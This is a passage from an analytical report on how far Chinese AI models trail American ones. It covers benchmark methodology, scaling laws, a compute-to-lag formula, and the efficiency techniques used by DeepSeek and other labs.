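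The same pattern appeared earlier, in CAISI's late-2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93.1% to 91.8%) but far lower on the hacking test Cybench (40.0% to 73.5%).

The order can reverse, however, when the gap is measured in months. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months old, so GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. American models had improved so quickly at these tasks that a large gap in points could amount to only a few months. Opus 4.6 solved 46% of the CTF-Archive puzzles, and GPT-5.5, released eleven weeks later, solved 71%.

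### How a revised index moved GLM-5.3

Artificial Analysis regularly replaces the tests in its index, and each replacement can change the gap between two models that have not changed. For example, when GLM-5.3 was new, it was effectively level with Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model on the index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

In early September Artificial Analysis revised the index twice within a few days. Among other changes, it replaced a programming test with a harder edition and a test on banking tasks with one on business software. Claude Fable 5 scored 50 on the resulting version 4.3, down from 60 on the version that yaroslavvb used in June. GLM-5.3 scored between 42 and 47, because it ranked above the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash (42) and below the American models that Artificial Analysis listed at the top, the lowest of which had 47. It was therefore three to eight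 points behind Fable 5 and six to eleven points behind the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both had 53.

In October, version 5 sharply widened the gap between GLM-5.3, which scored 32, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57, to 25 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leader by 12 points, whereas the best open model had trailed by 3 on version 4.3.

Artificial Analysis says it made these changes because the old tests were becoming saturated and developers could game the public ones. Its *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the American lead at less than three months, on an index of seven tests that included school mathematics competitions and multiple-choice questions. It has since retired all seven, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The gap measured in 2025 was therefore probably narrow partly because the tests no longer had enough difficult questions.

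But a harder test can also exaggerate a gap. Terminal-Bench-Science, which makes up 15% of version 5, counts a research task as solved only if the work passes every check. FrontierCode, another 15%, gives zero to a program that fails any essential check. A model that gets nine out of ten steps right can therefore score the same as one that gets none right. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but those scores don't show how close the failed attempts came.

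Scores on the new index also depend heavily on how much computing each model does per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs about ten times as much per task. At the lowest setting, it is only three points ahead of GLM-5.3 at maximum effort. Some of the American lead therefore comes from inference compute, and a comparison at equal cost might show a smaller gap or a different ranking.

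Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index because scores from different versions are not comparable. The index tracks models over time on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate from item response theory, the same family of methods CAISI uses.

### Public and private questions

Developers can train on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, because the questions circulate on the internet. Private tests avoid most of this problem. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included two private tests that it considered uncontaminated, and V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 on both. It scored 46% against 63% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 44% against 60% on PortBench, which CAISI built itself. GLM-5.2, two months newer than V4 Pro, scored no better on PortBench. On public science and mathematics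 tests, V4 Pro matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6.

The results from Artificial Analysis are less clear evidence that Chinese developers tune their models to public tests. Private or held-out questions now make up 60% of its index. Kimi K3.1 Pro is furthest behind on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions (37% against 68%). By the published weights, neither is in the private 60%. On AutomationBench, whose 657 office tasks are held out, GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% in September and GPT-6 Astra 68.5%, a small gap for a private test. The one test that Kimi K3.1 Pro leads, Terminal-Bench 4.0, is public. The size of the gap seems to depend at least as much on a test's difficulty as on whether its questions are private.

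### The dispute over CAISI's method

CAISI's estimate of eight months is among the largest recent ones, and there are several reasons to question it. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also sets the rules on chip exports and so has an interest in evidence that China is behind. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a NIST press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August 2026 that CAISI had lost two leaders within months. He also cited press reports that CAISI had been unable to publish some of its assessments. If those reports are right, the published evaluations may not be representative of all those it carried out.

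The size of the gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI weights its five domains equally, but its results for V4 Pro included only one test each for abstract reasoning and cyber attacks. Those two tests, on which DeepSeek was weak, therefore made up two-fifths of the total weight, while three mathematics tests on which it was strong made up one-fifth. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by about 5 percentage points on a simple average of the nine tests, and by about 8 when each domain has equal weight. Neither weighting is obviously correct, since a user who wants help with mathematics has different needs from one who wants to test a network for weaknesses.

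The statistical model also simplifies by assuming that one number describes a model's ability in every subject, so that GPT-5.5 should have the same advantage in odds on a mathematics problem as on a hacking puzzle of equal difficulty. This assumption fits poorly when a model is level with the frontier in one subject and far behind in another, and the model's average then depends on the mix of subjects. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the puzzles. Outsiders cannot repeat PortBench because CAISI has not released it, in order to keep the questions secret.

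However, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to report. CAISI used the same agent software and the same limits on computation for all models. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so it is unlikely to have run the model incorrectly. On the mathematics tests, it gave GLM-5.2 the instructions Z.ai recommends, without which the model would have scored 5% to 10% lower. Not all of its findings favour American models, since it found V4 Pro cheaper to run on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. It evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with the British institute.

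SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation project, also finds a clear gap. In November 2026 it tested 19 models on programming, mathematics, very long texts, following instructions and avoiding invented facts. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports scores of 73.6 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 61.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 50.7 for GLM-5.3, which puts Kimi about 16% behind Gemini and GLM-5.3 about 31% behind. Both gaps are smaller than those on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, but far larger than the 3% gap on LiveBench.

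## Theory: scaling laws and why a tenfold compute gap looks small

The simplest explanation for the small capability gap is that returns to compute are weak. This explanation rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to experimental results to relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by a similar amount.

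### Scaling laws for pre-training

In pre-training, the long initial training run, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers measure its error by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss falls as a power of the compute C:

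L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the formula assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text. It fitted the data over eight orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, whatever the starting point. The formula gives a loss of 1.66 at 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.48 at 10²⁵ and 1.32 at 10²⁶. The second tenfold step takes ten times as much additional compute as the first and lowers the loss slightly less. These runs are far larger than any in the experiments, so the numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve. Even the ninetyfold ratio between Grok 3 and R1 would lower the loss by only 20%.

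Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' fixed training schedule, which made runs on less text look worse than necessary. To test their result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so it took much less compute to run, and it was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range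 of tests, so two developers with equal compute can get quite different results.

Their formula for a model with N parameters and D tokens of text also has a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because language is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the error above E, so the absolute gains shrink. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, calls such scaling laws local empirical models because their exponents differ between settings.

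Users care about a model's capability rather than its loss, and how the two are related is a separate empirical question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigned a capability to each of 179 models and a difficulty to each of 38 benchmarks, chosen so that the difference between the two best predicts the scores. The method used no information about compute, yet the resulting capabilities rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

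The slope of that line is uncertain. One estimate comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Each generation used one training recipe, which helps isolate the effect of compute. The average slope is equivalent to about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. Pairs of models in Epoch AI's table give higher figures: about 11 points for Llama 2, 15 for Alibaba's first Qwen models and 20 for the Yi models from the Chinese firm 01.AI. All the models in these pairs were trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, far below today's frontier, and their scores have wide margins of error.

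### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

Since late 2024 developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the share of problems solved, R, grows with RL compute. They fitted this curve:

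R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Its middle is nearly straight, so multiplying compute by the same factor there again adds about the same amount to the share solved. Near the ceiling, more compute adds almost nothing.

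The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In tests on mathematics problems, computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A lab without that change could use ten times as much compute and still do worse than a lab with it. Most other choices changed only how fast the model approached its ceiling.

The simple rule is also less well tested for RL than for pre-training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a straight line fitted against log compute reliably predicted mathematics results only up to about twice the compute of the fitted data, and predicted coding and planning results less well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's loss after pre-training closely predicts how RL scales for that model. That would mean a lab with more pre-training compute also benefits during RL.

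In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared RL with inference compute, using OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models. On problems from an American mathematics competition, letting a model use 100 times as much compute per answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. By his estimate, RL needs about 10,000 times as much compute for the same gain. He also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the effect of a hundredfold increase in pre-training. His data were limited because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its best-known chart. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds that the RL data are limited, that methods have probably improved considerably since then, and that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference compute would have made possible.

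Reinforcement learning (RL) initially used so little compute that a lab with few chips could do it. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Ten times as much RL would have raised total training compute by only about a third. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that its RL used as much compute as its pre-training. At that level, as Ord points out, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A compute gap should therefore have held back Chinese reasoning models less in early 2025 than it does now.

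Benchmark scores also hide the compute gap because running a benchmark takes very little inference compute by a lab's standards. A lab with few chips can let its model reason about the test questions for as long as a rival with more chips can. The shortage shows up when the lab has to give the same reasoning time to millions of users.

### The lag formula

If equal ratios of compute buy equal steps of capability, a ratio of compute translates directly into a lag. Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and the follower has 1/R of the leader's effective compute today. The leader was at the follower's level t years ago, where g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives

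lag in years = log R / log g.

Two growth rates go into g, one for training compute and one for algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The usual figure for algorithmic efficiency is about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months per halving is equivalent to between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

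If training runs grow fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, g is 15, and a tenfold gap gives a lag of 12 × log 10 / log 15, or about 10 months. Ten months ago, the leader's runs were about a quarter as large as today's and its methods about two-fifths as efficient, so their product was about a tenth of today's. By the same formula, the average measured lag of seven months implies an effective gap of 15^(7/12), or about fivefold.

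Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate from the Llama slopes that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The estimate is very loose because the three generations of Llama give anything from no improvement to fiftyfold. A sixfold improvement makes g 30, compared with 5 if efficiency is left out.

| Yearly growth of the frontier's effective compute | Lag from a 7x gap | Lag from a 10x gap | Lag from a 16x gap | Effective gap behind a 7-month lag |
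|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x (compute alone) | 15 months | 17 months | 21 months | 2.6x |
| 15x (efficiency 3x) | 9 months | 10 months | 12 months | 4.9x |
| 30x (efficiency 6x) | 7 months | 8 months | 10 months | 7.3x |

The Institute for Progress's estimate of 13 months for a sixteenfold gap is close to the middle row, probably because it assumes similar growth rates.

Faster progress in algorithms shortens the lag because, in the formula, the follower has the leader's current methods and differs only in having fewer chips. When methods improve quickly, a smaller run with this year's methods soon overtakes a larger run with last year's. If the follower has to wait a year for each new method, this advantage disappears and the lag grows.

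The same calculation works in ECI points. According to *Trends in AI*, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Effective compute that grows 15-fold a year gains 1.18 factors of ten, so each factor of ten is worth about 12 points. The average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models in 2026 is then equivalent to a ratio of nearly five. Epoch's 90% range for that gap, 7 to 11 points, gives a ratio of about four to eight. (At 15 points a year, a factor of ten is worth 13 points and an 8-point gap is about fourfold.)

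This is mostly the seven-month result in other units, since 8 points at 14 points a year is seven months. Epoch directly measured a lag of only four months for the same models, but it counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months, much closer to the calculated seven.

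The estimate of 12 points per tenfold is somewhat uncertain because the 14 points a year include gains from reasoning, while the threefold efficiency estimate covers only pre-training up to 2023. Epoch found that models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, which would make a tenfold gap worth about 5 points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points, as the Llama slope implies, effective compute would have to grow about 33-fold a year to produce the frontier's 14 points. That growth rate is close to the bottom row of the table, and a tenfold gap would then mean about eight months.

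### What the formula assumes

The formula needs R for the training runs that produced the models, and the tenfold figure is only a stand-in for that.

It also requires the leader's compute to grow at a single steady rate. The fivefold trend follows the five largest runs at any time, and the compute for one company's main model can grow much more slowly. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about three times the compute of GPT-4, released 29 months earlier, which is 1.6-fold growth a year. GPT-5 scores 24 ECI points higher. At 9 to 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the larger run accounts for 5 or 6 of those points, and the rest must come from better methods, better data, reasoning and inference compute. The GPT-5 compute estimate is speculative, but even if the true figure were twice as high, the size of the final run would explain only a minority of the gain.

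A further assumption is that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found otherwise, attributing 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help larger runs more: the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, and the rebalancing of model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed. If newer methods behave the same way, smaller runs gain less from them, and the gap in effective compute is wider than the gap in chips.

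Individual pairs of models show how loosely the formula fits. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, GPT-5 should beat Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took less than a quarter of its compute, by about 8 points, but it leads by 5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and took about an eleventh of its compute. Even after allowing for six months of better methods, GPT-5 should lead by about 10 points, but it leads by only 2. The margins of error overlap in both cases, and a different slope would change the predicted leads, so neither pair is strong evidence about the labs' skill.

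### What is left to explain

With a tenfold compute gap and the middle growth rate, the formula predicts a lag of ten months. The average measured lag is seven months, which corresponds to a fivefold effective gap, so the other explanations need to account for only a factor of two. A Chinese lab could make up that difference by putting a fifth of its compute into the final run while its American rival put in a tenth. Distillation alone could also be enough, if the Institute for Progress is right that it recovers about half of a 13-month lag.

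The unexplained factor depends heavily on the inputs. It is over three for a sixteenfold compute gap and 1.4 for a sevenfold gap. For a tenfold gap, it is also 1.4 if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, which is well within the uncertainty of the growth rates. Counting only compute growth raises it to nearly four, but this is an upper limit because it ignores algorithmic progress. Logarithmic returns can therefore explain most of the puzzle, and nearly all of it under some reasonable assumptions. For the same reason, a seven-month lag is weak evidence that Chinese labs are unusually efficient.

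### When a small difference in score is a large difference in use

The claim that returns to compute are logarithmic depends on the scale used to measure capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so one more point could make a large practical difference or almost none. Epoch AI similarly cautions that equal steps on its own index, the ECI, are meant to be equally impressive, but the things people care about need not rise in equal steps with it.

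The testing organisation METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When Epoch launched the ECI, a 5-point increase corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a model with an 8-point lead has a time horizon about three times as long, for example six hours instead of two.

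Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the relationship directly and found that the time horizon rises exponentially with their capability measure C:

time horizon = e^(3.69 C − 4.58)

Capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Multiplying the two slopes (3.69 × 0.168) implies that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62, so ten times the compute lets a model handle tasks about four times as long. Returns to compute still diminish, but much more slowly than they would under logarithmic growth. The fit is good (R² = 0.85), but it covers models only up to about GPT-5, and any error in the Llama slope carries over to the exponent.

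Compounding errors are one likely reason for the exponential. Suppose a task has many steps, a single mistake ruins it, and one model gets each step right 99% of the time while another manages 98%. On a 10-step task they succeed 90% and 82% of the time. On a 100-step task they succeed 37% and 13% of the time. The better model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 69 steps, and the weaker one on tasks of about 34. A one-point lead on a nearly saturated test thus doubles the length of task a user can hand over. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so actual differences are probably smaller.

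The cost of failures can create a threshold below which a model isn't worth using, even if its benchmark score is close to that of a useful one. If a successful task is worth $100 and a failed one costs a net $150 to find and repair, a model that succeeds half the time loses its user an average of $25 per task, and one that succeeds 70% of the time earns $25. Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 weaknesses, while the best American models managed 20, which may reflect such a threshold.

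However, when a program can check the result, a weaker model can recover part of the difference by trying again. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 34% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench-Science and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Three independent attempts would raise the Chinese model's score to 71%, but the real gain is smaller because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Retries also use up inference compute, which Chinese labs have less of. For short everyday questions, the difference may hardly matter, judging by Arena votes.

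The capability lag does not depend on the scale of the scores, but it does not show how much capability improves in seven months. In the fit by Ho, Denain and colleagues, the frontier's time horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year, so a model seven months behind handles tasks about 30% as long. If the lag and the growth rate stay constant, so does that percentage, but the difference in hours grows every year. If American models handled six-hour tasks and Chinese models two-hour tasks, a year later they would handle tasks of about 46 and 15 hours.

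## Experiments on efficiency: what better algorithms save, and for whom

Better Chinese algorithms could explain the remaining factor of about two in the tenfold compute gap. DeepSeek has published its methods in unusual detail, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes ablation tests, in which researchers train two versions of a model that differ in one feature and compare the results. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals rely mainly on six techniques. These save different resources, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

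### Mixture of experts

Most of a language model's parameters are in blocks that process each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers split each block into many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one additional expert handles every token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

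Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows how much arithmetic this saves. According to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active per token, and trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the run needed about

6 × (4.8 × 10¹⁰) × (3.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This agrees with Cunningham's estimate. A model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would need 33 times as much compute, or 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 3 used.

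The real saving is much smaller than 33-fold, because a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs far fewer parameters than a mixture-of-experts model to perform equally well. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites two fairer comparisons. An early DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model matched Meta's dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Google's Switch Transformer trained about seven times as fast as a dense model that did the same arithmetic per token. By these figures, a dense model as good as LongCat 2.0 would take between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

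The technique also has limits. Meituan thinks the share of inactive parameters in such models has already passed its best level, so it put 135 billion of LongCat 2.0's parameters into a lookup table for short token sequences instead of adding more experts. Its previous model saved arithmetic in another way. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), some of that model's experts do no calculation, so the number of active parameters varies between 18.6 and 31.3 billion from token to token.

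Mixture of experts does not save memory. At one byte per parameter, LongCat 2.0's parameters alone fill the memory of 20 H100s. The design also adds communication, because a layer's experts sit on many chips and each token's data has to travel to the experts the router picked. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, and communication could have taken about as long as the calculation. Its chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek wrote software that sends the data for one part of the work while the chip calculates another, and it limited each token to experts in at most four machines.

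Routers also tend to overuse a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually penalize imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score when the router chooses. After each training step, it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

### Compressed memory and 8-bit numbers

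To generate each new token, a language model uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that each layer keeps in memory for every earlier token. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, with 128 numbers per key and per value, so standard multi-head attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers plus 64 for the token's position, about 57 times fewer, and rebuilds the keys and values when needed. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, V3's 61 layers need about 9 gigabytes instead of 512.

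MLA requires slightly more arithmetic but saves memory and reduces the time a chip spends reading from it, which is often the bottleneck when a firm serves users. The 57-fold figure somewhat overstates MLA's advantage, since many rival models already used simpler ways to shrink the same memory. DeepSeek relied on its tests of an earlier model, V2, as evidence that the compression does not harm quality.

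Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the speed of calculations in theory, and it halves the memory and traffic for those numbers. But 8-bit numbers cover only a narrow range of sizes. Developers scale the numbers so that the largest one fits, so a single outlier can push many small numbers towards zero. DeepSeek scales numbers in groups of 128, so an outlier affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 adds up 8-bit products with too little precision, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so it moves the partial sums into 32-bit format after every 128 elements. It keeps the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision throughout.

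DeepSeek tested training with 8-bit numbers on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling formula implies that cutting compute by about 5% would also raise the loss by 0.25%, which is a small drawback when the 8-bit calculations run up to twice as fast.

### Predicting several tokens at once

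In ordinary pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token at each position in a text. DeepSeek added a module that also predicts the token after that, so the model can learn more from the same text. The module is mainly one extra layer beside the model's 61, so it adds only a few per cent to the computation used in training. After training, developers can discard the module or use it to draft tokens ahead, which makes the model faster.

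DeepSeek ran ablations of this technique and of its load balancing at two sizes. The small models had 15.7 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The large ones had 228.7 billion parameters and trained on 540 or 578 billion tokens. Each cell gives the result without and then with the technique:

| Test | Multi-token, small | Multi-token, large | Load balancing, small | Load balancing, large |
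|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on general text (lower is better) | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 | 0.727 → 0.724 | 0.656 → 0.652 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 | 51.0 → 51.8 | 68.3 → 67.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 10.7 → 12.6 | 38.6 → 39.8 | 10.9 → 11.1 | 37.2 → 39.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 | 22.0 → 22.6 | 40.2 → 46.3 |

Multi-token prediction barely changed the error on general text, but it raised the large model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, by nine points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain is about 15 problems and may be partly chance. Both techniques raised the small model's general knowledge score and lowered the large model's. The results still support DeepSeek's conclusion that both techniques help on most tests.

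### Sparse attention

In ordinary attention, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. One merges the stored keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into a single entry, then selects a fixed number of entries for each new token to attend to. The other merges far more tokens into each entry and skips the selection. The model also keeps a small window of recent tokens to preserve fine detail.

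*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that, of the 41 layers with long-range attention in the smaller V4-Flash, 21 pick 512 entries for each new token and the other 20 read a memory in which each entry stands for 128 tokens. At the end of a million-token text, a new token therefore reads 512 entries in each layer of the first group and about 7,800 in each layer of the second, instead of a million.

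Selecting the entries also takes compute, which still grows with the square of the text's length because a small scoring network has to go through all the candidates for each new token. Meituan reduces this compute in LongCat 2.0 by scoring blocks of tokens roughly before looking at single tokens, and by sharing one selection between two neighbouring layers.

The savings from sparse attention matter mostly for long documents and for agents that work through long tasks. Sanderson and colleagues report that an earlier DeepSeek design sped up the forward pass of training 9-fold and the backward pass 6-fold. But V3's main pre-training used sequences of at most about 4,000 tokens, and at that length full attention takes little compute. Sparse attention therefore helps more with a shortage of inference compute than with a shortage of pre-training compute.

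### Reinforcement learning without a critic

During reinforcement learning, a developer has to decide whether an answer was better or worse than expected. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network called a critic to predict how well an answer will score. The critic is often as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and needs its own training. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward r counts relative to the group:

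advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all four answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. V3's rewards for mathematics and programming came from simple rules that check the final answer or run test cases.

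GRPO avoids the memory and computation a critic needs, but it uses inference compute to generate several answers per question. The V3 report does not compare GRPO with PPO, so the net saving for V3 is unknown.

### How fast efficiency improves

All six techniques are examples of algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate its speed. The simpler way is to pick a score, find successive models that reached it with less compute, and measure how fast the compute fell. Few models reach exactly the same score, so these estimates rely on a handful of data points, and some are absurd, such as 30,000-fold a year.

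The other method fits a statistical model to many results at once. For their estimate of roughly threefold a year, Ho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to more than 200 evaluations on two standard collections of text. In the later paper behind the sixfold estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k log F + b

where k is what extra compute adds and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They took k from the Llama families, then measured how fast b rose among frontier models. With the average k of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. A lower k gives compute less credit for past gains and leaves more for efficiency to explain. With k at 0.20, from Llama 2, efficiency improves fourfold a year, and with 0.12, from Llama 3.1, it improves twentyfold.

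Similar estimates do not always support one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, examines three estimates that the necessary compute halves every six to eight months. It argues that they measure different things, and that one measures the cost of running models rather than training them.

Epoch's article collects published estimates of pre-training progress that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The article's own guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, 10-fold progress would make the frontier's effective compute grow 50-fold a year. The lag formula then predicts that a tenfold compute gap produces a lag of seven months, the same as the measured average, so superior Chinese methods would not be needed to explain it.

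None of these rates shows which country's labs are more efficient. The article's author concedes that one of his papers assumed that all labs have equally good software at any given time. If that assumption is wrong, the paper's estimate could be far too high or too low.

It is also unclear how much of these rates comes from model design and how much from training data. At tenfold a year, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would add up to a millionfold gain. Epoch's article argues that changes in model design are unlikely to have produced so much and that better training data probably account for most of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the two separately. For model design, they moved from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model. For data, they moved from the roughly 9 billion tokens of web text on which GPT-2 mostly trained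 to a far larger and better-filtered 2025 collection. Data contributed more, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. A comparison cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points to smaller gains from data, since most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known evidence that scarce compute encourages efficiency. Training it took 2.8 million GPU-hours, against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is dense and was trained on the faster H100. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model beat Llama's on mathematics (61.6 to 49.0) and general knowledge (87.1 to 84.4), and the two had almost the same error on general text. Some of V3's engineering, especially the software that hides communication delays, addresses a problem that the H800 made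 worse. Meta had enough chips to train a simple dense model, so it had less reason to economise.

But Llama 3.1 was five months older than V3, and Meta was not the most efficient American lab. Several of V3's methods came from firms with plenty of chips. Google researchers developed much of the mixture-of-experts design, and DeepSeek took the idea of multi-token prediction from researchers at Meta. Scarcity may have pushed DeepSeek to adopt and combine such methods early, but that doesn't mean scarcity produced them.

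According to Interconnects, Z.ai is probably far more compute-efficient than OpenAI or Anthropic, since GLM-5.3 came close to the American frontier with about 750 billion parameters, a third of Kimi K3's size. The article gives other reasons for Z.ai's success, not all of which concern efficiency. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while American labs often spend months on testing. GLM-5.3 handles only text and probably covers a narrower range of tasks. American data companies also sell Chinese labs training tasks for reinforcement learning.

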